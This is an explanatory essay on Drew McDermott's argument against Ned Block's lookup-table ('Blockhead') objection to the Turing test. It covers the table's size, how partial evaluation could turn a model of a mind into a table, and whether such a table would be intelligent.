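# Drew McDermott on whether a table-lookup program could pass the Turing test

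## Block's lookup machine and how large it would be

In the Turing test, a judge holds a typed conversation with an unseen party and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss. Philosophers have argued since then about what passing the test would prove. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described an imaginary machine that would pass by looking up each reply in an enormous stored table. He argued that such a machine has no intelligence at all, so sensible conversation does not prove intelligence.

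Almost everyone who hears this argument accepts it, according to Drew McDermott (2013), who tries to refute it in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He argues that the table could be an intelligent program mechanically rewritten into another form, in which case we can't simply assume that it is unintelligent. *Minds and Machines* published the paper in 2014, and some of its numbers differ from those in the July 2013 preprint.

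McDermott (1949–2022) joined the Yale faculty in 1976 and worked on artificial intelligence, cognitive science and planning, according to an obituary (Beecher & Bennett, *Drew V. McDermott*, 2022). He thought computation might explain minds, and in *Mind and Mechanism* (2001) he offered a computational theory even of consciousness.

### The rules of the test

McDermott fills in some of the details that Turing left open. The conversation lasts one hour and is text only, and a program passes if the judge can then do no better than chance at picking out the human. One guess by one judge cannot establish a probability, so a proper test is a series of interviews, each with a different judge. This standard is much stricter than the one in Turing's own forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts his prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would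 have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

The judge goes first and may type up to 500 characters a turn. McDermott would also like to bar pictures made of characters, such as a large 4 built from rows of x's. He admits that a determined judge could get around any such rule by spreading the question over several turns.

Block's argument depends on the time limit, because no finite table could cover conversations of unlimited length. People type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of different conversations fit into an hour, and a finite table can hold a reply for every point in each of them. Block concedes that his machine depends on some upper bound, but he points out that people do too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. For any length the organizers choose, programmers could in principle prepare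 a large enough table.

The judges must also not communicate with each other. Every interview uses the same table, so two judges who typed the same remarks would get identical replies. Either judge alone would find the conversation normal, but if they compared transcripts, the repetition might reveal that they had been talking to a program.

### A list of conversations, or a tree

Block begins with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. He keeps only those that read as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense throughout, and he calls them sensible strings. "Sense" is broad enough here that nonsense is a sensible reply if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense." To make the replies convincing, the programmers would have to imagine a specific person with a specific history. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype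 to answer silly questions.

McDermott supplies a sample conversation. The judge types, "It's so sunny today." The lookup program searches its list for conversations that open with exactly those words, picks one and prints its second line, "Gee, the forecast was for rain." The judge answers, "Yes, I lied." The program then searches for conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The program produces this joke by comparing strings of characters and copying out the next one. It never analyzes a sentence or consults any information about the weather.

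The list form needs a marker at the end of each turn, which McDermott adds, because otherwise the program could not tell whether "Veni, Vidi, Vici" was one remark or three. Block also describes a tree form, which is easiest to explain with chess. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook on the philosophy of mind, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine a diagram for a player who has the black pieces. The top row shows every legal opening move for White. Under each move, chess experts have written the best answer. Each answer is followed by all of White's legal second moves, again with the experts' answer to each, and so on. Someone with no skill at chess could play very well by following the diagram.

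The tree form of the lookup program works in the same way, with remarks in place of moves. At each of the judge's turns, the tree has a branch for every remark the judge could type, and at each of the program's turns it has only one branch, which contains the reply. Game theorists call this a pure strategy, a plan that settles in advance what one player will do in every situation that can arise.

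The tree and the list produce the same behavior, and either is easy to convert into the other. Exactly one path leads from the top of the tree to each point where the program must speak. The remarks along that path, paired with the program's next reply, form one entry in the list, and the entries for all such points make up the whole list. Merging entries for as long as they begin alike, and branching where they first differ, rebuilds the tree.

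There is one wrinkle. In Block's original list form the program chooses at random among the conversations that match, so the same remarks could draw different replies on different days. The equivalence holds once the programmers settle on a single reply for each situation, as Block himself has them do in the tree form. The list then becomes shorter as well. If the judge's remarks fix everything the program says, the entries need to record only the judge's side, and part of the table looks like this:

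| The judge's remarks so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| It's so sunny today | Gee, the forecast was for rain. |
| It's so sunny today, and in the next turn: Yes, I lied. | I guess I pass the first part of the test! |
| Looks like rain | My garden can use it! |

McDermott stores a time in milliseconds with every character of every reply, because a careful judge could catch the program by its timing as well as its words. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a program that answered both at the same speed would look suspicious, as would one that paused at random. The table does not record the timing of the judge's typing, because McDermott has each of the judge's remarks reach the program in one piece. Otherwise, a judge could type "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. To handle such questions,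 the table would need entries for every possible timing of every possible remark.

Philosophers often call the machine Blockhead, though that name tends to refer to a more ambitious version, in which a table of bodily stimuli and responses controls a humanlike robot for a whole lifetime. McDermott discusses only the version that converses by typing, which he calls the Humongous-Table Program. He reasons that if this simpler version has mental states, the more complicated one presumably does too.

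### The intelligence of a toaster

Block designed the machine to refute a definition of intelligence. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, which dull and brilliant people both have. Defining it as the ability to pass the Turing test would make it depend on the judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd or be fooled by a stupid one. So Block first repairs the definition on his opponents' behalf, making intelligence the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be." He also grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without circularity.

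The definition is a form of behaviorism, the view that having a mental state consists in being disposed or able to behave in certain ways. It includes the word "capacity" because of standard objections to that view, such as that a paralyzed person may be in pain without showing it, or that a good enough actor may show every sign of pain without feeling any. These objections fail against the repaired definition. Paralyzed people, and clever people who play dumb, still have the capacity to answer sensibly even if they never use it, and it is hard to see how an actor could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Block agrees that this is hard to see, but offers the lookup program as an example of perfectly faked intelligence.

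The program has the required capacity because its table contains a sensible reply to whatever the judge may type, so it is intelligent by the definition. But Block says that anyone who knows how it works can see that it "has the intelligence of a toaster." Any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. So the capacity for sensible conversation is not sufficient for intelligence, and the definition is false.

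Block draws a more general doctrine from this, which he calls psychologism. It holds that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet only one of them be intelligent. Psychologism excludes only some kinds of processing, such as the lookup program's, so Block says it does not restrict intelligence to creatures built like us. If Martians wrote for our journals and traded with us, and psychologists then found that Martian minds worked on quite different principles, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent.

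Block's argument depends almost entirely on the toaster remark. He has no theory of what intelligence requires beyond "richness" of processing, and he says he wishes he could say more about it. He thinks he can do without a theory, much as a person can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without knowing exactly what life is. That is a fair way to argue if the lookup program's lack of intelligence is as obvious as a paper clip's lack of life. McDermott thinks it is not, and that people find it obvious partly because they have never pictured the machine properly.

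### No shortcuts

Most people who imagine a program that fakes conversation picture something far smaller than Block's table, perhaps something like ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist, using about two hundred lines of code by Block's count. The program looked for key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father," it printed one of its stock lines about fathers. It changed "me" to "you," and when it found no key word, it could return to an earlier sentence containing "my." It did surprisingly well in short conversations with people who were not trying to expose it.

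McDermott suspects that people's intuitions about Block's argument come largely from chatbots. People know that chatbots are trivial, vaguely suppose that one ten times as long would survive an interview ten times as long, and conclude that a trivial program could pass the test. Block's machine is unrelated to such programs. McDermott separates the two with the first of his three ground rules for a fair discussion, which requires the lookup program to be exhaustive. It must contain a separate entry for every course the conversation can take.

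In his example, a judge says early in the interview that his name is Pradeep and warns that he will ask about it later. When he does, the program should answer "Pradeep." Another judge might have said Fred, Michio, or any of a huge number of other names, and for each name the tree needs a complete copy of everything that could follow, identical except for the name. A programmer who saw this would immediately want to store the name in one location (a register) and print its contents when the question came up. That would reduce all those copies to one, but ground rule 1 forbids it.

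That can seem pedantic, because Block himself was willing to make the program smaller. He suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has a vocabulary of 850 words. He remarks that real people misread sentences, get bored and ramble on without listening, so a program could do the same and still perform as well as most people. It might combine a fairly small number of trees with tricks like ELIZA's. He admits that such reductions only postpone the explosion in size, but thinks they might postpone it long enough.

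McDermott answers that "one man's tricks are another man's trade." A register that holds the judge's name is a very small piece of memory for facts. With enough devices of this kind, the program becomes an ordinary one, with ways of representing what it has learned and of following a topic. Describing it as a lookup table with a few tricks added would then be absurd, and nobody could call it trivial just because it started out as a table. He says the burden of proof lies with whoever claims to have an almost exhaustive program that passes the test while avoiding all the hard research problems.

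Nearly all the remarks a judge could type are meaningless jumbles of words, and "Huh?" would answer almost any of them. A defender of Block could therefore object that most of the table is unnecessary. But to use one entry for all the jumbles, the program would have to tell a jumble from an odd but meaningful sentence, which takes some grasp of grammar and meaning. The rest of the conversation also couldn't be the same after every jumble, since the judge might ask a minute later what the third word had been. McDermott notes that when branches of the tree share what comes after them, the program in effect loses the information about how they differed.

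### Counting the entries

If the rule holds, the size of the table depends on how many different strings the judge can type. A standard keyboard set has 95 characters, counting the space, so a judge with 500 characters to fill can produce 95^500 strings, or about 7.3 × 10^988. Almost all are gibberish, and McDermott reduces the number by restricting what the judge may type. A remark may have at most 85 words, which must come from a dictionary of the 10,000 most common ones, except that the judge may use up to 40 characters for invented words such as names. The judge may also add up to 10 punctuation marks next to words.

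In the preprint, McDermott arrives at 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs, by what he calls an extremely crude estimate. Most of the exponent comes from word choice, since 85 free choices from a 10,000-word dictionary give 10^340 combinations. In the published version, the number is about 10^445.

The preprint's figure, the smaller of the two, counts only the branches for the judge's opening remark. McDermott compares it with the volume of the observable universe, which he puts at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths. The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10^-35 meters, far smaller than any particle that physicists can probe. Even if each cube of that size could hold an entire branch, the branches for the judge's first turn would fill more than 10^182 universes. Even in Basic English, which has 850 words, there are about 10^249 possible remarks of 85 words, still far more than the number of cubes in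 the observable universe.

McDermott assumes roughly 50 exchanges in the hour-long test. If the judge has N possible remarks at each turn, the program needs N replies for the first turn, N^2 for the second, and N^50 for the fiftieth. The number for the last turn is so much larger than all the others combined that the total is effectively N^50. Raising a power of ten to the fiftieth power multiplies its exponent by 50, and McDermott gives a total of about 10^17,500 in the preprint.

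His own factors, 50 turns with 10^367 possible inputs each, give a larger total, which should be about 10^18,350. (The printed figure matches 10^350 inputs per turn, so perhaps it is left over from an earlier draft.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports about 10^22,278 entries for the published paper, which agrees with 50 turns of somewhat more than 10^445 inputs each.

The totals are too high in another respect. Fifty remarks of 500 characters come to 25,000 characters, and to type them all in an hour a judge would need to average about seven characters a second without stopping to read a reply. With 25 full-length turns instead, the preprint's figure drops to about 10^9,175. At this scale, even an error that halves the exponent doesn't affect the argument. Tricks of the Pradeep kind don't affect it either. If a register let the program treat a million different remarks as one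 at each of the 50 turns, the exponent would fall by 300, from 18,350 to 18,050.

Block's 1981 estimate was far lower than McDermott's. He started from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed "utterly arbitrarily" that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences in an hour. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His figure is lower mainly because he used turns of 20 words rather than 85 and left out sentences that make no sense.

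That omission is hard to reconcile with Block's own definition, which requires a sensible reply to any input, including an ungrammatical sentence. On the other hand, his 100 sentences include the program's replies, which add nothing to the count in the tree form because the judge's remarks determine them. Counting only the judge's 50 sentences would give 10^750. Block was not much concerned about the exact number, since he held that his machine had only to be logically possible, even if no universe had room for it.

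## How McDermott turns a model of a mind into a table

Block suggested a way to build his enormous table, in a passage that McDermott quotes. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, creatures the size of electrons might agree to do the recording, and the finished table might fit inside a human head.

McDermott accepts the infinitely divisible matter but not the creatures who write the replies. They would have to imagine how Aunt Bertha would react to each remark, so they would have minds of their own, and their job would be closer to acting than to programming. His second ground rule is that the table may not be the recorded work of thinking beings.

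### From one actor to a recorded crowd

He argues for the rule with a chain of cases, the first of which is obviously cheating. An actor sits at the other end of the line and improvises as Aunt Bertha. No program is involved, and nobody would accept the actor as a computer contestant.

In the next case there are 10^367 actors, one for each remark the judge could open with. Before the judge types anything, each actor records what Aunt Bertha would say in reply to one of these remarks. When the judge's remark arrives, the system plays the matching recording, and all the actors start on the next turn. McDermott says that the judge is still talking to a group of actors, over a line with a delay. With 10^734 actors, the group can stay two turns ahead of the judge, and with 10^1101, three turns ahead. Fewer would be enough if they thought faster. With enough actors, the group can record the whole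 tree before the judge sits down. He argues that if none of the earlier groups was a legitimate contestant, this one isn't either.

One might object that the delays in these cases are short, and that after a long enough delay the judge is no longer communicating with the actors in any sense. McDermott replies that "no credible boundary, even a fuzzy one," separates delays long enough to end communication from shorter ones.

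He is probably right about the length of the delay, but the last case differs in another way. In every earlier case, the judge's remarks reach the actors, who need to know which way the conversation has gone before they can record the next layer. In the last case, the remarks reach no one. Block makes this distinction when he compares his machine to a two-way radio. Both pass on someone else's intelligence, but the person at the far end of a radio has to hear the questions, while the machine's programmers can affect the conversation only through what they stored beforehand. So he credits the machine, unlike the radio, with its own capacity to give sensible replies.

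McDermott sides instead with the philosopher Richard Purtill, who argued in 1971 that if a programmer wrote the answers, the judge is comparing two sets of human answers, one of which happened to come through a computer. Block would agree that the answers display the programmer's intelligence. He compares his machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them. Block infers that the machine has no intelligence of its own, while McDermott concludes that it should not be in the contest.

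In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) also treated recordings as a special case. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine might signal feelings artificially, by "an easy contrivance." Turing took this to mean devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to play it at suitable moments. He doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could defend its choice of words under sustained questioning. The lookup program is an awkward case for Turing because, on Block's account of how it was made, it is a recording with a great many switches, yet it would answer such questions well.

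If actors may not write the table, it must come from somewhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky also asked where such a table would come from in a 2008 blog post, *GAZP vs. GLUT* (a GLUT is a giant lookup table). He thought that a philosopher who imagines one in someone's skull has assumed something hugely improbable and should explain how it got there. But McDermott is discussing what is conceivable, so he allows that the table might have come into existence by chance, perhaps in the Big Bang. This would also avoid the problem of outdated knowledge, since a modest team of actors would have had to start so long ago that Aunt Bertha might never have heard of agriculture. However, chance could equally produce a table that settles every mathematical conjecture people care about, or one that composes like Mozart, and almost all the tables it could produce would print gibberish.

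Block mentions in passing that the programmers could instead work out what Aunt Bertha would say from a psychological or physiological theory of her. He thinks this would not affect his point. McDermott takes up this possibility in his refutation, but replaces the programmers with a computer program.

### A computational model of Aunt Bertha

Under the third ground rule, we set aside phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, and assume that a computational model of the rest of the mind is possible. A model of Aunt Bertha, in McDermott's sense, types what she would type and also has a state corresponding to each psychological state she could be in. In that state, the model believes and intends whatever she would. This is a form of functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its role in the system that has it.

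He gives four reasons for the rule:

- Much of cognitive science already assumes that such models are possible, and he thinks the research has been enormously successful.
- If even a model of every neuron, synapse and gland left out something crucial, it is hard to see how there could be a scientific psychology. If an approximate model of Aunt Bertha's brain is possible, someone could adapt it to simulate her taking the test.
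- Turing proposed the test for computers. If no computer can model a mind, nobody could ever carry out his experiment.
- The lookup program is itself a computational model, though an impractical one that covers a single hour of typing.

The last reason is weak, because the lookup program certainly models what Aunt Bertha types, but whether it models what she thinks is in dispute. The third is much better, at least against Block. Block says that if people ever make an intelligent machine, they will presumably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence will then be its own. So he can hardly object to treating such a program as possible. Someone who thinks that no program could have a mind can reject the rule, but doesn't need a lookup table to discredit the test. McDermott would grant that person that a program that passed was unintelligent, but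 he would treat this as a claim about something impossible, like a perpetual-motion machine.

The model can also be deterministic, meaning that the same remarks always produce the same replies. A real person's replies would vary a little, if only because of sights and sounds in the room, but no judge could detect the difference in a single interview. If the program needs random choices, its makers can generate them while building it. The program could still vary its moves in a series of tic-tac-toe games, because it would remember the earlier games and so start each one in a different state.

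### What the tree leaves open

McDermott's first argument concerns the tree form and relies on the concept of a finite-state machine. Turing illustrates this with a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. Two small tables describe the whole device. One gives the next position for each current position and lever setting, and the other shows which position lights the lamp.

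A digital computer with a limited store is a machine of the same general kind with far more states. Turing put the number for the computer then running at Manchester at about 10^50,000, which is more than the number of entries in the lookup tree on any of McDermott's estimates. That computer's store held only some 165,000 bits, so a machine does not have to be enormous to have an enormous number of possible states.

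Suppose the model of Aunt Bertha runs for an hour. We can draw every course the hour could take as a tree, with a new branch wherever the judge could type something different. If the model keeps some trace of everything that has happened, it never returns to an earlier state, and two different conversations never leave it in the same state. Each point in the tree then stands for a different state of the model, and the tree has the same shape as the tree form of the lookup program.

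The diagram records which reply and which state come next, and nothing about how the machine gets there. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine the tree "inscribed" on a chip, which McDermott says suggests a sort of microfiche that a computer reads. Engineers put finite-state machines on chips in another way. They choose a pattern of bits for each state and build circuits that compute a function

T : S × I → S × O

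where S is the set of states, I the possible inputs and O the possible outputs. Given the current state and the judge's remark, the circuits produce the next state and the reply.

McDermott estimates that about 50,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes, would be enough to give every state in the tree its own pattern. (The corrected total of 10^18,350 entries needs about 61,000 bits.) The circuits could be far larger, since their expected size for a randomly chosen function grows exponentially with the number of bits. But a function based on a good theory of Aunt Bertha is not random, and a program of manageable size might compute it. The bits might encode statements such as "the judge's name is Pradeep," or the connection strengths of an artificial neural network, and the steps between states might be the same computations an open-ended model would carry out. The tree is compatible with all of this, so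 its existence does not show that the machine is trivial.

Language models, which repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a limited stretch of preceding text, are a real example. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any such model is equivalent to a finite table of the probabilities of moving from one stretch of text to the next. The paper estimates that the table for GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries. That table would describe GPT-3's behavior completely, but no computer stores it. GPT-3 instead computes the probabilities it needs from the preceding text.

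### From a loop to a list

McDermott's second argument is about the machine that really does search a list, which a defender of Block can still call trivial after accepting all this. He starts with the model and rewrites it, in steps that don't change its behavior, until it is in list form. Compilers, the programs that prepare other programs to run, routinely make such changes. For example, they may replace a loop that performs one action per pass with a longer one that performs three, so that the computer spends less time checking whether to continue.

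To simplify the proof, he assumes that the model runs on a single processor and that nothing interrupts it except an alarm after one hour. It then consists of one loop:

```
loop(beliefs):
    read the judge's remark
    react to the remark, using beliefs:
        type a reply and form new beliefs
    loop(new beliefs)
```

The last line starts the loop again with the updated beliefs. The store of beliefs doesn't have to contain all of Aunt Bertha's attitudes. A general dislike of people, for example, might show only in how the code for reacting works. According to Theorem 1, if the loop runs for one hour, steps that preserve its behavior can turn it into a series of "if" statements that corresponds to the list form.

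As written, the loop would run forever if the alarm didn't stop it. McDermott adds a variable for the time left, which starts at one hour. On each pass, the program subtracts the shortest time in which the judge could have typed the remark and the time it took to type the reply. The program stops when no time is left. The variable may overstate the time remaining, because a slow judge uses more than the minimum, but it never understates it, so no conversation is cut short. The variable also guarantees that the rewriting will end.

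After the instruction to read a remark, McDermott inserts a test for every remark the judge could have typed. One branch reacts to "It's so sunny today," another to "Looks like rain," and so on, through 10^367 branches in the preprint. At first every branch contains the same code for reacting, which makes the program longer, but within each branch the remark is now known.

McDermott calls this step input anticipation and lists it among his new transformations, but the idea was already familiar. *Eta-Expansion Does The Trick* (Danvy, Malmkjær and Palsberg, 1996) describes it as folklore that specialists called "The Trick." When a value has a finite number of possibilities, a programmer can list them all and prepare a separate version of the program for each.

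**Partial evaluation** means doing in advance whatever a program can do with the inputs it already has. Jones, Gomard and Sestoft's *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (1993) explains it with a program that takes two inputs. If the first is available now, partial evaluation produces a specialized program that needs only the second and often runs much faster.

In each branch of the model, the remark and the beliefs are known, so the rewriting procedure can compute the entire reaction in advance. For the remark "It's so sunny today," it replaces all the code for reacting with an instruction to print "Gee, the forecast was for rain," with the right timing. It also computes the new beliefs and the time left. Wherever the model would have drawn a random number, the procedure draws one during rewriting and writes it in as a constant.

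Each branch still ends with an instruction to restart the loop. To unfold the loop, the procedure replaces that instruction with a fresh copy of the loop and fills in that branch's beliefs and remaining time. The copy reads the judge's second remark, so the procedure branches again on all 10^367 possibilities and works out each reaction. This gives (10^367)^2 branches for the second turn. The procedure repeats this for later turns until every branch has run out of time.

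By now the program consists of tests inside tests, and McDermott flattens it with two more changes. First, he gives each remark its own variable. The original loop used the same variable for every remark, so a second remark would have replaced the first, and the program could no longer have checked the earlier one. Second, he moves the inner tests out and adds the outer conditions to them. For example, a test for "Yes, I lied" that used to sit inside the branch for "It's so sunny today" becomes a separate statement: if the first remark was "It's so sunny today" and the second was "Yes, I lied," print "I guess I pass the first part of the test!"

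The tests for one remark come first, then those for two, and so on up to the longest conversation that fits into an hour. Each test pairs the judge's remarks so far with the reply to print, as an entry in the list form does. No sane programmer would lengthen a program this way, but McDermott answers that Block's supporters invented a world in which storage is no constraint, and that in such a world the rewriting is no stranger than the table.

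### Where the beliefs go

The model starts with stored beliefs, such as that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, and may add others during a conversation, such as that the judge is called Pradeep. During the rewriting, each unfinished branch has its own version of these beliefs, which the procedure uses to work out the next replies. The procedure discards that version once the branch runs out of time.

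The finished list therefore has the reply "Herb" in a huge number of rows, wherever the judge has just asked in any wording for the name of Bertha's husband, but it has no entry for the fact that Bertha is married to Herb. McDermott calls this "behaviorist heaven," because any fact about what the program believes has become an extremely long but finite list of facts about how it would respond.

Stored information disappears in this way in ordinary uses of partial evaluation. *Partial Evaluation, Part 2*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, has an example with two variables, y and z. The program sets y to 1, repeatedly adds 1 to both variables while y is less than 3, and then prints z. Since the values of y are known in advance, the program reduces to three instructions: add 1 to z, add 1 to z, print z. The variable y is gone, but its effect remains in the number of additions.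 The notes call this "converting data into control."

### A table with twelve rows

This invented example is small enough to write out in full. The judge can say only three things, "I'm Ann," "I'm Bob" and "Who am I?", and the conversation lasts two turns. The program can store one name and starts with none. When the judge gives a name, the program stores it, replacing any earlier one, and says hello. When the judge asks "Who am I?", the program answers with the stored name or, if there is none, says it doesn't know.

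To convert this program, we count turns instead of minutes. We branch on the three possible first remarks, work out the reply and the stored name in each branch, and then branch on the three possible second remarks. There are 3 rows for the first turn and 9 for the second:

| First remark | Second remark | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| I'm Ann | (none yet) | Hello, Ann. |
| I'm Bob | (none yet) | Hello, Bob. |
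| Who am I? | (none yet) | I don't know. |
| I'm Ann | I'm Ann | Hello, Ann. |
| I'm Ann | I'm Bob | Hello, Bob. |
| I'm Ann | Who am I? | You're Ann. |
| I'm Bob | I'm Ann | Hello, Ann. |
| I'm Bob | I'm Bob | Hello, Bob. |
| I'm Bob | Who am I? | You're Bob. |
| Who am I? | I'm Ann | Hello, Ann. |
| Who am I? | I'm Bob | Hello, Bob. |
| Who am I? | Who am I? | I don't know. |

The lookup program that uses this table has no place to store a name. It answers "You're Ann" to a judge who began with "I'm Ann," and "You're Bob" to one who began with "I'm Bob," because the two conversations match different rows. The choice of row now carries the information that the stored name used to carry.

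The original program stores less about the conversation than the model of Aunt Bertha does. Apart from the turn count, it has only three states: no name, Ann and Bob. It is in the same state whether the judge has said "I'm Ann" once or twice. The conversion still gives every history its own row, so the table grows fast. A third turn would add 27 rows, for a total of 39. With fifty turns, the table would have 3 + 9 + 27 + ... + 3^50 rows, or about 10^24. The program would stay the same size, since it would still store one name and only its turn limit would change.

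In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that because such tables are finite, any fundamental barrier to computers passing the Turing test would not come from computability theory. That field studies what programs can do with unlimited time and memory.

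## Whether the table is as intelligent as the program it came from

The finished list types exactly what the model of Aunt Bertha would have typed, with the same timing. McDermott asks at which step of the conversion the program stopped being intelligent, given that its abilities never changed. If Bertha has a Ph.D. in mathematics, he says, the model is "a pretty sharp cookie," and so is every later version, including the list. He sees no plausible step at which a program that started with mental states could lose them.

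Block can reply that if psychologism is true, steps that preserve behavior need not preserve intelligence. McDermott assumes what Block denies when he appeals to unchanged abilities. The comparison with compilers helps him only a little. Nobody thinks a chess program understands less chess after a compiler unrolls its loops, but the unrolled program still does nearly all the same computing, while the lookup table does almost none of it.

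The lack of a sharp boundary also does not show that the two ends of a series are alike. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, eventually there is no heap, although no single grain makes the difference.

### One reply at a time

The conversion has clearer stages than the heap. Each round computes the replies for one more turn. After one round, the program prints a stored reply to the judge's first remark and then runs the model's full code to answer the second. After ten rounds, the first ten replies are stored and the program still has to compute the eleventh.

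The small program that stores a name goes through the same stages. After one round, it has three stored replies and three copies of the code for the second turn, each with its own stored name. If the judge then asks "Who am I?", that code still reads the name. After the second round, no code that reads the name remains.

So a defender of Block can answer McDermott's question without picking an arbitrary step at which the intelligence disappears. Each round of the conversion moves the thinking for one turn from the test to the preparation, so the program loses its intelligence gradually, over about fifty rounds. Halfway through, it is like a student who has memorized answers to every question the examiner might ask in the first half of an oral exam but must think during the second half.

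*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) suggests another way to measure the loss, called "intelligence density." For a lookup table, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries divided by the number of bits stored. A table with one reply for every possible 100-word conversation, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary, has 10^400 entries and a density of about 10^-400. By this measure, the program becomes less intelligent as the conversion multiplies its branches. However, a measure that falls with size would presumably also fall when a program's loops are unrolled, so it seems to reflect compactness more than thought.

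### What causes the next reply

In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson try to say what the lookup machine lacks. They hold that intelligence requires trains of thought in which earlier thoughts cause later ones in the right way. If a brain scientist's probe caused the crucial thought that let you announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture (a famous problem about prime numbers), your announcement would not be a sign of your intelligence.

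They say that everything governing the later replies in a lookup tree exists from the start. The conversation determines only which point in the tree is active and doesn't change what that point contains. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe affects what the cook does next, but not what goes into the sauce.

Block makes a similar demand in a footnote. He thinks some systems run by little people manipulating symbols would be intelligent. He says we are justified in denying intelligence to other such systems because their states do not affect one another the way our mental states do.

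McDermott answers that the role of the earlier states differs in detail from their role in a longer-lived program, but not in kind. The list never returns to an earlier state, but hardly any complex computation does. If a judge typed the same remarks again, the list would repeat the whole conversation with no memory of the last one, but so would any physical system that someone could reset to its original state after an hour.

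These replies are correct, but they don't address the main complaint. McDermott's discussion of finite-state machines supplies a better reply for the tree form. A diagram of the model of Aunt Bertha would also show every state in advance, and the conversation would determine only which state is active. If the tree form's circuits compute each new state from the previous one, its later states depend on its earlier ones just as the model's do.

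The list form has no such defense. Suppose that in the third turn Bertha concludes that the judge is a liar. The model stores that conclusion once, and changing it would change all her later replies. Nothing in the list corresponds to the conclusion. Even replacing the third reply with gibberish would leave the tenth the same, because McDermott shortened the entries to the judge's remarks alone.

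The list carries over only a record of what the judge typed from one turn to the next. That record is a kind of memory, and it helps cause the later replies. But no conclusion in the machine ever leads to another, and this is more than a difference of detail from the model. I-think-therefore-I-answer is therefore not a fair description of the machine, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson have the stronger argument in this exchange.

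### The clerk and the table

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott calls this misplaced anthropomorphism, the mistake of picking out one part of a computer, treating it as a person, and crediting the computer with only as much understanding as a person would need for that part's job.

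McDermott points out that computers consist of layers, so it is unclear which one to judge. The Java virtual machine, which runs Java programs, consults a table of codes to determine its next step. Another machine beneath it looks up instructions to run the Java machine. McDermott regards the lookup program as one more interpreter of this kind, and the table as the program it runs. He adds that the machine might remember being asked to solve three arithmetic problems, but would never remember looking up the answers. People likewise do not remember sending signals between parts of the brain.

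McDermott is right that a simple search mechanism proves nothing by itself about the table's intelligence. The processor that ran the original model would also only fetch and carry out simple instructions. But Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson generally distinguish a system from the part that carries out its instructions. In their version of John Searle's Chinese Room, a man called Tex follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters that he can't read. They conclude that when the rulebook is detailed enough to control a robot that walks around Kowloon, the whole system understands Chinese, although Tex does not. Their causal objection to the lookup machine is also about the whole system.

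Block's own reason for calling the machine unintelligent is that its information processing is "of the most elementary sort," which doesn't depend on a clerk or on who wrote the replies. In a footnote, he applies this reason to a table that came about by cosmic accident. Its jokes would not echo anyone's wit, yet he says the machine would be just as unintelligent. For the same reason, he can say that deriving the replies from a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha would change nothing essential.

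McDermott's best answer is that we should consider the table as a whole, which is far from elementary. But in a fifty-turn conversation, the machine prints fifty stored replies, and the other 10^17,500 or so contribute nothing. A processor running the model also takes simple steps, but it takes a great many, and each uses the results of earlier ones. Block never says how much of this processing a machine needs to be intelligent. That is a gap in his view, though the table would fall short of almost any standard he might set.

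The cosmic accident raises a further problem for McDermott. A table produced by chance could match, entry for entry, one produced by his conversion. The two would work identically, so if the structure of the converted table makes it intelligent, the accidental one is intelligent too. McDermott seems willing to accept this. He says that most random tables would have no psychological states, but he asks how anyone could rule out that those able to pass the test are "hyperoptimized" versions of a respectable mental model.

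The same reasoning applies to an identical table written by actors, but ground rule 2 bars that table because it merely transmits the actors' mental states. Unless origin matters, McDermott can hardly say that one of two identical tables transmits other people's thoughts while the other has thoughts of its own. If it does matter, the intelligence seems to belong to the table's source, much as Block said it belonged to the programmers.

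### Running Aunt Bertha in advance

The actors were not a defect for Block's purposes. A LessWrong commenter with the username NedBlock (2010) wrote that the whole idea is to have "live intelligent humans" store the replies, and that the resulting machine has the intelligence of a jukebox. McDermott claims that his conversion avoids any such enactment because the transformations are "perfectly mindless," although the model itself has mental states.

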